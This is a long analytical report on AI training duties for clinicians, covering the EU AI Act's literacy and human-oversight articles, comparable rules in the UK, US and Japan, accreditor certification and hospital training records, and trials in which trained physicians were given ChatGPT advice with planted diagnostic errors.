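In *EU AI Act* (2026), the German learning platform AI Campus welcomed the fact that the duty was kept. AI Campus had an interest in this result because it offers free courses to help organisations comply.

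The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) concludes that the new Article 4 requires no specific outcome. The old version did not require an organisation to prove one either. The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of questions and answers that Inside Privacy dates to 7 May 2025, said that employers did not have to measure their employees' knowledge.

The amendment still changes what a regulator or court can ask. Suppose a ward's nurses take a course on the sepsis alert, and most of them still believe afterwards that no alert means no sepsis. Under the old wording, somebody could argue that the nurses' literacy was insufficient and that the hospital could have done more. The new wording gives the hospital a good defence if it chose a course that suited those nurses and that alert. A hospital that did nothing would have breached both versions.

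### What overseers must be able to do

Article 14 is mainly about the product. It requires the provider to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, and to supply it in a way that enables the overseers, as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
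- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or halt the system safely with a stop button or something similar.

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the Act with the changes marked, shows no change to this list or to Article 26(2).

Article 14's list includes both noticing an error and being free to act on it, and it names automation bias, which few laws do. But the prescribing experiment suggests that being aware of a bias is different from resisting it. Article 14 also mentions over-reliance but not rejecting good advice, so a clinician who dismissed half of a tool's correct warnings could still meet most of the items on the list. The Act doesn't set a minimum rate for detecting errors or a maximum rate for rejecting correct advice.

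Article 26(2) requires the hospital to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence and training. Article 4 covers what the employer must do but sets no such requirement for the overseers themselves. A hospital that runs a good course and then assigns oversight to a radiographer who learned nothing from it has probably met Article 4 but may still have breached Article 26(2).

Article 26(2) does not specify how much competence is necessary or how a hospital should test for it. The most natural reading is that overseers need enough competence to do the things listed in Article 14 with the particular tool they use. A general AI course would rarely provide that. In its 2025 questions and answers, the European Commission added that relying on the instructions for use was not sufficient under Article 26.

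Overseers also need authority and support. Even a well-trained junior doctor lacks authority if they recognise a bad recommendation but have no power to depart from it. A radiologist with too little time to look at the unmarked parts of each image arguably lacks support. Article 26(3) leaves hospitals free to organise their own resources, so the Act sets no minimum reading time or staffing level.

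### Which clinical tools, and from when

Articles 14 and 26(2) do not apply yet. The 2026 amendment postponed them, along with the other rules for high-risk systems, to dates that depend on why a system is classified as high-risk.

The first route is Annex III, a list of sensitive uses that includes the triage of emergency patients. The rules for these systems apply from 2 December 2027. The second is Annex I, a list of EU product laws that includes the medical device regulations. AI covered by those regulations is high-risk if an independent body must assess the product before sale, as is the case for most diagnostic software. The rules for this group apply from 2 August 2028.

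| Clinical tool | Usual position | Articles 14 and 26(2) apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms | Medical device (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
| Sepsis alert sold as a medical device | Medical device (Annex I) | 2 August 2028 |
| Software that ranks emergency patients by urgency | Listed use (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| Ambient scribe that only drafts notes | Usually not high-risk | Not applicable |
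| General chatbot used for background reading | Usually not high-risk | Not applicable |

Article 4 sets the main training duty for scribes and chatbots, and for now it is the only one of the three articles that applies to any of these tools. A product's legal classification can change with its intended purpose. A scribe that also suggests diagnoses may count as a medical device, and an emergency triage tool may fall under both annexes.

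Older systems may be exempt for longer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the rules will cover Annex III systems already on the market before December 2027 only if they are substantially modified afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. The European Commission's answers, which predate the amendment, describe the same kind of exception for high-risk systems in general. If the exception applies to medical devices in the same way, a private hospital could buy an image reader in 2027 and use it for years without coming under Article 26(2).

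The amended Act allows the Commission to limit some high-risk rules where device law already gives equal or better protection. The Commission must specify those limits by 2 August 2027. The limits could affect Article 14 but not Article 26, so the hospital would still have to choose competent overseers.

In December 2025, the Commission proposed a separate reform that would go further. It would revise the medical device regulations and move them from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. Only a few of the Act's provisions apply to high-risk products in Section B. Articles 14 and 26 are not among them, and on a literal reading neither is Article 4. The July amendment has already moved machinery to Section B, and Lewis Silkin notes that the Commission may now write AI requirements into machinery law instead.

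If Parliament and the Council agree to the same move for medical devices, the August 2028 date will mostly stop mattering for image readers and sepsis alerts. Training requirements for the people who oversee these tools would then depend on what the Commission puts into device law. Hospitals would still have duties under Article 4 for scribes, chatbots and other tools outside that law.

### Certificates, records and enforcement

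No EU rule requires a clinician to hold a certificate in AI. In its 2025 questions and answers, the European Commission said organisations need no certificate to comply with Article 4 and "can keep an internal record" of training and other guidance. It set no special requirements for healthcare. According to the references in the Interface brief, the Commission updated the questions and answers on 27 July 2026, the day the amendment took effect.

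National regulators may be firmer about records. *AI literacy*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, quotes the amended Article 4 and confirms that organisations need no certification or standardised course. But it recommends that they record the type, content and duration of the measures they took, and who took part. It also recommends regular evaluation, for example to see whether the measures met their objectives.

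Most of the records that the Bundesnetzagentur wants organisations to keep show attendance at training. Only the evaluation could show that anyone learned something, and the regulator lets organisations choose the method. A hospital could count a satisfaction survey as an evaluation, or it could ask radiologists to find errors in a set of test images.

The main reason the regulator gives for keeping records is legal protection. It warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, especially if it leads to harm, and says that good records will let an organisation prove its compliance at any time. The European Commission has published more than 40 examples of literacy programmes, but warns that following one does not create a presumption of compliance, so hospitals can't get the same protection by copying someone else's course.

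National authorities have been responsible for enforcing Article 4 since August 2026. Germany is leaving supervision of already regulated products with their existing regulators, according to the Bundesnetzagentur (2026). Before the amendment, RTR, the Austrian regulator, noted that the AI Act itself sets no administrative penalty for breaching Article 4. National law can set one. The European Commission said in 2025 that penalties had to be proportionate and would be more likely after an incident caused by poor training or guidance. People who are harmed may also be able to sue under national law.

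The Act does not provide for authorities to check literacy measures regularly in advance, so a hospital's training records may be examined most closely after an AI error has harmed a patient. A list of names would show that the clinician attended a course, but an investigator would also need to know whether the course covered that tool and that kind of error to judge its relevance.

### Rules in the UK, the US and Japan

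The United Kingdom has no equivalent of Article 4. The General Medical Council, which regulates doctors, relies on its ordinary standards. Under *Good medical practice*, doctors must work within the limits of their competence and keep their knowledge and skills up to date, whatever tools they use. These standards imply that doctors who rely on AI should have learned enough to do so, but they do not require a course on AI.

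The UK's device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, deals mainly with manufacturers. UK device law requires them to supply the information needed for safe use, taking account of the training and knowledge of likely users. NHS England addresses training more directly in its 2025 guidance on ambient scribes, advising organisations to train the people who use them. It also expects clinicians to check what the software has written before relying on it.

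The British government also offers training to workers in general. Interface reports that the government aims to train 10 million of them by 2030, through partnerships with companies including Google and Microsoft. People who complete short courses on its AI Skills Hub earn a government-backed digital badge, though no general law requires one. The EU's legal duty on employers does not come with a credential.

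The United States has no general federal requirement to train clinicians in AI. An executive order promotes AI literacy through schools, teacher training and apprenticeships, but Interface notes that it does not require employers to take part. A voluntary AI risk framework from NIST, the federal standards institute, calls for staff to receive risk training relevant to their duties.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI products that count as medical devices, but not how doctors practise. Its rules for prescription devices require labelling that tells licensed practitioners how to use the product safely. This assumes that a licensed doctor with the right information can use the device properly, which the mammogram experiments give some reason to doubt.

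Federal law can be much stricter about training for specific technologies. Under the FDA's mammography quality rules, doctors must have at least eight hours of training in a new type of mammography before they interpret those images independently, and the facility must keep records of their qualifications. The training requirement is set in hours and does not measure whether doctors miss fewer cancers. It applies to new ways of taking the image, such as digital mammography, but not to AI software that marks the image.

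Some states regulate the use of AI in care without requiring training. A 2025 Texas law allows practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates and tell patients they are using it. California requires a disclaimer when generative AI writes a clinical message to a patient, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. Both laws rely on a clinician's review, but neither requires the clinician to have practised finding errors. Otherwise, US hospitals follow their own policies and accreditors such as the Joint Commission.

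Since 2022, Japanese hospitals that claim the highest additional fees for managing radiology services have had to manage AI image-reading software safely under guidelines from the relevant specialist societies, with a full-time diagnostic radiologist in charge. Japan's health ministry has also held since 2018 that the doctor makes the final decision when using AI in diagnosis. The fee rule makes one qualified person responsible for the software, but it includes no test of how well the other doctors who read images with it catch its mistakes.

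| Place | Training in AI for clinicians | Training record |
|---|---|---|
| EU, all AI | Employers must support AI literacy, by training or other means | Regulators advise or allow one |
| EU, high-risk AI (from 2027 or 2028) | Overseers must have the necessary training and competence | No set form, though a hospital would need evidence |
| UK | Assumed by professional standards, and recommended for ambient scribes | No AI-specific legal duty |
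| US | Assumed by device labelling, with no general federal duty | No general federal duty for AI |
| Japan | Largely assumed, with a radiologist in charge of the software at hospitals claiming the fee | Not part of the fee rule |

### Is a duty without an outcome worth having?

The best argument for the new Article 4 is that there is no agreed way to measure what the old one required. Interface cites a 2024 review by Lintner, which found that the validated tests of AI literacy were built for students and the general public, and that few had undergone more than basic validity checks. If the law demanded a "sufficient" level without a sound test, hospitals would probably buy whichever certificate looked safest. Interface recommends against certification for now because it could become a formality and encourage untested courses.

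Flexibility also suits hospitals. A uniform syllabus would cover too much for a receptionist who uses a chatbot to draft letters and too little for a radiologist who reads scans with AI. Both will also need to learn more when the software changes.

Cost is a weaker argument against an outcome test. The European Commission expected its whole package of AI amendments to reduce compliance costs, but an outcome test need not cover everyone. If a hospital gave all 5,000 employees a one-hour course, it would use 5,000 hours of staff time, about three years' work for one full-time person. Testing 40 radiologists for three hours each on images with seeded errors would take 120 hours, plus the time needed to prepare the cases. The test would cost much less, and the hospital would learn more about oversight in the department that uses the software.

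The main objection to the new duty is that an organisation can meet it without anyone becoming more competent. It could play a video, save the attendance list and never find out whether anyone understood it. The wording partly guards against this, because employers must take account of what people already know and how they use AI. A hospital that showed receptionists and radiologists the same general video would struggle to explain how it had considered those differences. But these conditions affect the choice of course, and staff might still learn nothing from a suitable one.

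Training could also teach the wrong skills. Interface observes that workplace training often focuses on productivity and using the tools, while people also need to understand how the tools fail to use them responsibly. Lessons in writing better prompts would help a doctor get more out of a chatbot, and an employer could plausibly count them as support for AI literacy even if they didn't cover how the chatbot fails.

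According to the PDF edition of the Interface brief, no published evidence shows that any AI literacy programme does what Article 4 requires. This lack of evidence was a serious problem when the law required a sufficient level of literacy. It matters less for compliance now, because an organisation can meet the new duty whether or not its programme works.

A duty of effort is probably a fair compromise for the workforce as a whole until better tests exist. It is harder to defend for clinicians who oversee high-risk systems, because their task is narrow enough to test with seeded errors. Interface proposes a documented competence assessment for these people, repeated at least once a year or whenever the system changes. Article 26(2) already requires them to be competent, so regulators could ask for such an assessment as evidence without another amendment.

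## How do hospitals and accreditors record training?

US hospitals have no general legal duty to train clinicians in AI, so the nearest thing to a common standard comes from accreditors, independent bodies that inspect hospitals and approve those that meet their standards. Joel Klein, a health system executive interviewed in TechTarget's *Inside Hackensack Meridian's first-in-nation Joint Commission AI certification*, notes that the federal government relies on accreditation by the Joint Commission, the best-known accreditor, when deciding which organisations can take part in Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans. The Joint Commission's AI guidance and certification are voluntary, but hospitals that need its accreditation for other reasons are likely to pay attention to them.

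### What the Joint Commission and CHAI ask for

The Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), whose members include health systems, patient groups and technology companies, released *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare* in September 2025. The last of the guidance's seven elements is education and training. At a minimum, the two bodies want each hospital to "define and document" how users will get information about an AI tool and training for their role. Staff should also know where to find that information and the hospital's AI policies. The two bodies ask hospitals only to consider teaching general AI literacy, and let them decide which tools need training before launch and which need it regularly.

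This minimum covers the hospital's plan. A hospital could meet it with a page stating that every radiologist takes a one-hour course before using the mammography software. The guidance doesn't call for a test or a list of who took the course. An auditor couldn't tell from that page whether anyone had attended.

CHAI (2026) followed the guidance with eight playbooks on 27 May 2026, including one on education, training and feedback. More than 100 healthcare organisations contributed. That July, CHAI summarised the playbooks for community health centres in New York in a slide deck, *AI Governance in Community Health* (2026). The slides list training for specific uses of AI as a "must have", and general literacy and role-specific training as a "nice to have". This seems inconsistent with the 2025 guidance, which included role-specific training in the minimum. CHAI may be using "role-specific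 training" to mean courses for a whole profession, whatever tools its members use. Training for one use of AI is closer to what a radiologist needs to oversee one product. CHAI also advises clinics to track and report who has completed training, which goes further than the 2025 minimum.

On 1 June 2026, the Joint Commission launched its certification of how organisations use AI, which does not certify the AI products themselves. US hospitals and health systems can apply even if the Joint Commission does not accredit them (Joint Commission, 2026). The standards cover five areas, one of which is transparency, education and training. William Walders, the Joint Commission's chief digital and information officer, says in Healthcare Dive's *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?* (2026) that the standards include training specific to the role and the use of AI. His colleague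 Ken Grubbs adds that the standards set out principles and let each organisation work out how to apply them. Two certified hospitals could therefore keep very different records, one with observed tests and the other with a list of completed videos.

Hackensack Meridian Health, a New Jersey system with 18 hospitals, became the first to earn the certificate in July 2026. It gives employees both role-specific training and general AI literacy, according to *Hackensack Meridian 1st system to earn Joint Commission AI certification* in Becker's Hospital Review. The Joint Commission's review took three weeks. The commission chose which staff to interview and which tools to assess, and examined how Hackensack Meridian scored each tool's risks. Klein, Hackensack Meridian's chief digital and information officer, describes these steps in detail to TechTarget but mentions no test of whether clinicians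 could spot a wrong recommendation.

Most of the preparation came earlier. BENZAIT, a consultancy that had worked with the system since 2021, collected evidence for each standard and helped update the system's procedures, which now set training requirements for staff and the board. BENZAIT's founder, Ralph Whalen, says in Biz New Orleans' *BENZAIT Powers Nation’s 1st Healthcare AI Certification* that the underlying framework had been in use for four years. BENZAIT sells this kind of help and plans to sell software for it, so it benefits if hospitals think certification is hard to get without help.

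URAC, another US accreditor, has its own AI programme. In *Under the Microscope*, Gaikwad (2026) describes going through it and presents it as health care's first AI accreditation and a way to make AI governance trustworthy. Like the Joint Commission's certificate, URAC's accreditation goes to an organisation, so it can't show whether a particular clinician has learned to catch a tool's mistakes.

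### From an attendance entry to a clinical privilege

Evidence about individual clinicians has to come from the hospital's own records. The table lists the forms these records can take, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Form of record | What it establishes | What the clinician may still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance entry | The clinician finished a course | Any knowledge of the tool |
| Passed test | The clinician knew the answers that day | The habit of checking on a busy shift |
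| Observed sign-off | A qualified person watched the clinician do the task properly | The same care when nobody is watching |
| Access lock | Nobody without a valid record can open the tool | Whatever the underlying record leaves out |
| Clinical privilege | A committee has approved the clinician for the activity | Skill with this tool, unless the committee asked for proof of it |

The first three forms differ in how much they prove about the clinician. An access lock or a privilege controls who may use the tool, and it proves only as much about the clinician as the record it is based on. For example, a lock that opens once the clinician has watched a video proves no more than an attendance entry.

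The Kansas Health Institute, a nonpartisan research organisation, published *The AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* in August 2026. A hospital completes parts of it by ticking boxes and filling in names. The template requires everyone the policy covers to complete training before using any approved AI tool, and the hospital must document that they did. The policy can cover agency staff, students and volunteers as well as employees.

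KHI offers three ways to document completion: an entry in the learning management system (the software that assigns courses and logs who finishes them), an electronic attestation, or a signed form. The form has spaces for name, job title, signature and date. The signer confirms having read and understood the hospital's AI policy, but confirms nothing about any tool. Other bodies also focus on completion. The *AI Third Party Risk Guide* (2026) from the Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition that advises the US government, includes a training completion checklist and a curriculum.

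A learning system can usually store a test score as well as a course completion. The KHI template would let a hospital require clinicians to understand a tool well enough to evaluate its output and identify errors. A test would be the obvious way to check that ability, but the template has no field for a result. A hospital that adopted it unchanged could require the ability and record only that clinicians had completed the course.

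In some other areas of medicine, accreditors already expect more than a course. Clinicians who sedate patients for procedures must show competence in skills such as monitoring the patient, assessing the airway and responding to complications. These clinicians' personnel records must include verification "through direct observation rather than education only", according to Joint Commission International's *SIG FAQ Hospitals 8th Edition*. The Joint Commission's review guide for a separate certification, on the use of health data, also includes a session on competence assessment. An AI standard could draw on both the observation requirement and the assessment session.

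To assess how well a clinician oversees AI, an observer would need cases with confirmed answers. Someone who watches a colleague sedate a patient can usually see a mistake, but a senior radiologist who watches a colleague accept a wrong AI mark may be fooled by the same mark. In the 2023 mammogram experiment, wrong marks fooled the most experienced readers more often than not. The observer would also need to record how many right recommendations and how many wrong ones the colleague rejected.

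For high-risk tools, which include sepsis models and software that flags X-rays, the KHI template requires both training and written approval from a named official. A hospital could automate this control by having its login system check the training record and refuse anyone whose entry is missing or out of date. Automatic blocking suits tools that a clinician chooses to open, such as an ambient scribe, but it is riskier for alerts. Correct alerts prevented many mistakes in the prescribing experiment, so hiding one from an untrained nurse could harm the patient. It might be safer to show the alert and notify a manager. Hospital access controls can't stop a doctor from opening a public chatbot on a phone.

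Clinical privileges are a hospital's permission for a named practitioner to perform a given activity, such as a type of surgery. A committee of senior doctors normally reviews the practitioner's qualifications first. The KHI template includes an option for hospitals to require a specific privilege for certain high-risk AI documentation tools and for what it calls AI-assisted autonomous image reading. It doesn't list that option for the much more widely used software that marks images for a radiologist to check.

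The template also includes a rule that staff may use AI for a high-risk task only if they can do the task without it. This makes sense because a radiologist who can't find a cancer unaided is unlikely to notice that the software missed it. But the rule isn't enough, since the screening readers that Taib and colleagues tracked would have met it and still made omission errors once they could see the AI's marks. To learn how staff perform with AI, a hospital has to test them while they use it.

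### Training as a control in a hazard log

National Health Service (NHS) organisations in England can also record training in a hazard log. Under the safety standard DCB0160, an organisation that deploys health software keeps this log of what could go wrong, how likely and how serious each problem is, and how the organisation controls it. A clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician, oversees the work. A practice that trains its doctors to reread the notes an ambient scribe drafts can enter that training as a control against faulty notes.

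In *Logging the hazard* (Healthcare Today, September 2026), Tim Cooper, a general practitioner (GP) and clinical safety officer, calls training the missing safeguard for AI scribes. He cites a review that found about 40% of UK GPs used one. The UK device regulator confirmed in July that scribes which only transcribe, summarise and draft notes are not medical devices, so a clinician's review of their output is a critical safety control. Cooper thinks almost nobody has been trained to do this.

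Cooper is also a clinical director at Heidi, a company that sells AI scribes, and the article is a sponsored feature. He discloses this interest and says he has every commercial reason to talk about benefits instead of risks. But his argument can also benefit a vendor, because if the missing safeguard is a better-trained reader, the practice takes on more of the work of catching omissions and the company faces less pressure to prevent them. Safety engineers generally prefer to design hazards out of a product, and they consider training one of the weaker controls because it depends on people remembering it. Cooper is still right that someone has to read the notes carefully as long as scribes make mistakes.

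A practice that enters training in the log needs proof that the training reduces the risk. Suppose a scribe leaves something important out of 20 in every 1,000 notes, and the GPs who sign them notice half of the omissions, so ten faulty notes enter the records. The practice then runs a course, adds it to the log and halves its estimate of the risk to five faulty notes per 1,000. That estimate is correct only if the GPs now notice 75% of the omissions.

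If only 80% of the notes come from GPs who took the course, and their colleagues still notice half, then

0.8 × trained GPs' detection rate + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.75,

so the trained GPs would have to notice about 81%. An attendance list could support the 80% in this calculation but says nothing about the 81%.

The practice therefore needs evidence that the control is in place and that it works. To show that it is in place, the practice needs up-to-date training records for the people who use the scribe and evidence that their course covered omissions. To check that it works, the practice could give GPs draft notes with details removed on purpose and compare how many of the missing details they notice before and after the course. If the practice has only the attendance list, it can still enter the training in the log, but should leave its estimate of the risk unchanged.

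### A sample record for one radiologist

A useful training record must list the person, the tool, and what the person could do with it on a given date. This example is invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Person | Dr R. Okafor, staff number 20417 |
| Role | Radiologist, breast screening |
| Tool | Software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms, with its product name and vendor |
| Software version | 4.2 |
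| Course content | Two hours on the cancers that version 4.2 tends to miss, what its suspicion scores mean, and how to read the unmarked parts of the image |
| Assessment result | Rejected 14 of 20 wrong recommendations and 4 of 40 right ones |
| Date | 12 October 2026 |
| Expiry | 12 October 2027 |
| Retraining trigger | A major software update, a change to the threshold for marking, or an incident involving the tool |

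Two of the triggers, the update and the incident, come from a list in the KHI template, which also includes changes in the law and gaps found in the annual policy review. A change of threshold belongs among the triggers because it changes how likely an unmarked image is to contain a cancer. If the hospital raises the threshold to reduce false marks, the software will leave more cancers unmarked, and a radiologist who learned to trust unmarked images at the old setting will trust them too much.

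Suppose the vendor releases version 5.0 in March 2027. It handles dense breast tissue better but misses more of the small calcium deposits that can be an early sign of cancer. If the training records include the software version, the hospital can find everyone who trained only on 4.2 and retrain them. Otherwise, Dr Okafor's entry will look valid for another seven months, even though her course taught her to look for what version 4.2 tended to miss.

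A hospital might be able to work out the version from the training date if it kept a list of when each update went live. The KHI template makes this difficult because its register of approved tools has columns for purpose, risk level, and approval and review dates, but not for version. Its sample contract requires vendors to tell the hospital about material changes before making them, so the hospital should hear about version 5.0. Someone would still have to identify whose training the update had made out of date.

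If the record omits the result, Dr Okafor and a colleague who took the same course but rejected only 2 of the 20 wrong recommendations would have the same entry, "completed". The hospital might then ask the colleague to read alone on a weekend, or to train new staff.

A single overall score would be better than nothing, but it can mislead. In the report's first example, clinician A accepted every AI recommendation and made slightly fewer mistakes overall than clinician B, who has the same detection and false rejection rates as Dr Okafor. On a test with that mix of cases and a pass mark of 89%, the hospital would approve A and fail B.

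For this reason the record should show the two results separately. It should also give counts alongside percentages. Dr Okafor caught 14 of 20 wrong recommendations, or 70%, but with so few cases her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 46% to 88%. A colleague who caught 140 of 200 would have the same percentage with a much narrower plausible range.

### What records are good for, and what they cost

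The most immediate use of training records is to find people who use a tool but have no record of training on it. If 60 people log in to the mammography software in a month and 51 have a current training record for it, the hospital has nine people to contact. Some may be agency staff who arrived after the course. A hospital can make this check with simple attendance records, as long as they name the tool.

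Records also let people outside the department check what it has done. The KHI template suggests an annual report to the hospital's board that covers training compliance alongside incidents and approved tools. *AI Governance in Health Care*, by the law firm Baker Donelson, suggests that in litigation, certified hospitals could offer independently validated evidence of responsible practice, and that organisations without a comparable framework may face more scrutiny. If an AI tool missed a cancer, a good record would show whether the radiologist's training had covered that version of the tool and that kind of cancer.

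Critics can fairly object that hospitals will end up recording completion for its own sake. Completion is easy to count, so managers will tend to aim for 100% and treat it as proof of safety. Walders told Healthcare Dive that health systems do role- and use-specific training well. They are certainly experienced at assigning and logging courses, but completion rates can be high even if nobody has learned to catch a wrong recommendation. Hospitals would do better to keep the records, since they would know even less without them, and add a test result for the few tools that could do serious harm, reported separately from the completion rate. The sedation rule is a precedent for asking for more where the risk justifies it.

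Records can also help a hospital shift blame to the clinician. Under the KHI acknowledgement form, violations may lead to disciplinary action, up to dismissal. The template also makes radiologists fully accountable, professionally and legally, for the reports they sign, and makes supervising doctors fully accountable for work their trainees produce with AI. If a tool's error harms a patient, the hospital could produce the signed form and argue that the clinician knew the rules, even if the course never mentioned that kind of error and the clinician had little time to check each image.

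A detailed record offers some protection against this. If Dr Okafor's entry shows that her training covered version 4.2 and the error happened under 5.0, the hospital has to explain why it didn't retrain her. If a colleague's entry shows a detection rate of 10%, the hospital has to explain why it let that person read alone. But the record protects clinicians only if they can see their own entries and the hospital can't quietly rewrite them later. A fair investigation would also need information about working conditions, such as staffing levels and reading times, which no training record contains.

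Small hospitals complain instead about the work involved. CHAI's slides list community health centres' difficulties, including limited IT, stretched compliance teams and staff turnover that makes it hard to keep training up to date. Walders told Healthcare Dive that the Joint Commission had considered specifying more closely who should sit on a hospital's AI governance body, but dropped the idea after thinking about hospitals where the chief operating officer also fixes the boiler and sometimes draws blood.

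Keeping the records need not take much work. A hospital with three radiologists and one image-reading tool needs three entries, which would fit in a spreadsheet. Testing is harder, because somebody has to find cases with confirmed diagnoses and the right mix of AI errors, and a small hospital may see too few cancers in a year to build a set. A hospital with only one radiologist also has nobody to observe them. CHAI advises small organisations to explore sharing services with their peers, and test cases would be good to share. One set of mammograms, read with one version of the software, could serve every hospital in a region that uses that version.

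## Do physicians trained in AI still follow wrong advice?

All the physicians in three recent trials from Pakistan had finished a course on using large language models before the researchers tested them, so a hospital employing them could have recorded their training as completed. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, a computer scientist at the Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS), ran the trials with colleagues there and at hospitals in Lahore. In the second trial, physicians with access to ChatGPT advice containing planted errors did markedly worse than colleagues whose advice was accurate. The trial had no untrained physicians for comparison, so it can't show whether training works, although some commentators take it as proof that training doesn't.

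### The course and the test

The physicians in the first two trials had 20 hours of training. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* says the training in the second trial covered what LLMs can do, how to write prompts, and how to evaluate the output critically. LUMS describes similar training for the first trial, including how to recognise when the AI gets things wrong. This training was closer to the work of oversight than a course on privacy or productivity, but it was still general, since nobody taught the physicians which kinds of case the software tended to get wrong.

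Physicians had to complete a course to enter the trials, and the registered minimum was less than 20 hours. The public registrations of the first trial, *Diagnostic Reasoning With and Without AI Support* (Akhtar, 2025), and of the third both required at least ten hours. Completing a course shows only that a physician attended, so when a physician accepted a wrong diagnosis, the trials can't show whether they had never learned to check the advice or had learned to and didn't.

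The three trials used much the same test. Physicians read a case and listed three possible diagnoses, with the findings that supported and opposed each. They then chose the most likely diagnosis and suggested up to three next steps. In the second trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (AEA RCT Registry, 2025), each plausible diagnosis earned one point. The findings, the next steps and the final choice earned one point if partly right and two if fully right. Reviewers who didn't know which group a physician was in marked the answers, and the total was converted to a percentage.

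This scheme matches the one Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) developed for the US trial of 50 physicians mentioned at the start, reported in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. Under their rules, a wrong diagnosis earned no points, but sound reasoning about it could still earn some. A physician who followed bad advice could therefore keep a fair part of the score. The percentage measures the overall quality of a physician's reasoning, not how often physicians detected wrong advice.

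### What an LLM added for trained physicians

The first trial tested whether trained physicians diagnose better when they have an LLM. Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 60 licensed physicians to use either GPT-4o alongside their usual resources or the usual resources alone. Each physician had 75 minutes for up to six cases.

*The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports that, among the 58 physicians who finished, those with the LLM scored 71.4% on average, compared with 42.6% for those without it. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 27.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of plausible values) of 22.8 to 32.2. Both groups took about ten minutes per case.

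The LLM alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who used it, so on average a physician would have scored higher by copying its answers. The physicians may have rejected good suggestions or written worse prompts than the researchers did. But LUMS reports that physicians outscored the AI in 31% of cases, where copying would have made their answers worse. Qazi says these cases involved warning signs and context that the AI had apparently missed.

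The 27.5-point gain is much larger than the 2-point difference (95% CI −4 to 8) that Goh and colleagues found in their US trial in late 2023. Their trial did not include an AI course, and 14 of the 50 physicians had used an LLM once or never. Training may not account for the whole gap of about 25 points.

| Trial | Score with LLM | Score without LLM | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pakistan, 2024–25 (averages) | 71.4% | 42.6% | 27.5 points |
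| United States, 2023 (medians) | 76% | 74% | 2 points |

Another explanation is that the Pakistani physicians without an LLM scored low, which accounts for almost all of the extra benefit in Pakistan. In the table, the Pakistani physicians scored 31 points lower than the untrained Americans without an LLM, but less than 5 points lower with one. The Pakistani group without an LLM had also taken the course, and 20 hours of learning about ChatGPT is very unlikely to have made them worse at diagnosing without it.

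The low score could reflect harder cases, stricter marking, less clinical experience or poorer reference sources. The Pakistani trial also used a newer model and allowed 15 more minutes. The course may well have contributed to the 71.4% score, but we can't tell how much because no untrained physicians in Pakistan took the same test with the same LLM.

Results also vary among trials for reasons unrelated to training. The US trial used GPT-4 for diagnosis. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 92 practising physicians made patient-management decisions using either the same model or conventional resources alone. GPT-4 raised scores, though physicians using it took longer, according to *AI Consilium* (2026), which summarises both trials. It also cites a review by Wang and colleagues, who found that the benefit of an LLM varies with the model, the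 study design and the type of case.

Even so, Andrew Parsons, who co-authored the US trial, told UVA Health that its findings "likely mean that we need formal training in how best to use AI". *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* mentions recent work suggesting that LLMs may help more when physicians also receive AI-literacy training. Both are reasonable hypotheses, but the US trial and the first Pakistani trial couldn't test them because neither varied the training.

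### Planted errors in half the cases

The second trial comes closer to measuring oversight. It ran from June to August 2025 with 44 physicians, randomly assigned to two groups of 22. Everyone worked through six cases in 75 minutes, with a ChatGPT-4o recommendation available for each. The recommendations were all accurate for one group, but the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six for the other.

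*When you work with intelligent machines, who gets to name the diagnosis* (Bihorac, 2026) describes one of these seeded errors. A 55-year-old woman had trouble swallowing, drooping eyelids, and weakness that got worse during the day. Her blood contained antibodies associated with myasthenia gravis, a treatable disease in which the immune system disrupts signals between nerves and muscles. The advice suggested amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control movement, and cited an electromyogram, a test of electrical activity in the muscles, that appeared nowhere in the case.

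A physician could catch this error by recognizing that the antibodies and the pattern of weakness point to myasthenia gravis, or by checking the case notes for the electromyogram, which isn't there. The second check takes little specialist knowledge, and a course on evaluating AI output could reasonably teach it.

Consulting ChatGPT's advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in each group did so. The results below cover all participants, including those who didn't.

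| | Accurate advice throughout | Errors in 3 of 6 cases | Adjusted difference (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct top-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

The unadjusted gaps between the averages are smaller, at 11.6 and 14.4 points. The adjusted figures come from the researchers' statistical model. Either way, the difference is much larger than chance would easily produce, even with only 44 physicians.

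### How much worse were the flawed cases?

The 14-point figure understates what happened when the advice was wrong, because it averages over six cases and only three of them contained errors. The average gap is

average gap = ½ × gap on clean cases + ½ × gap on flawed cases.

If physicians in both groups did equally well on the three clean cases, the first term is zero. The gap on the flawed cases is then 2 × 14.0, or about 28 points, with a plausible range of 17 to 39. The same calculation for the top-choice diagnosis gives a gap of about 37 points.

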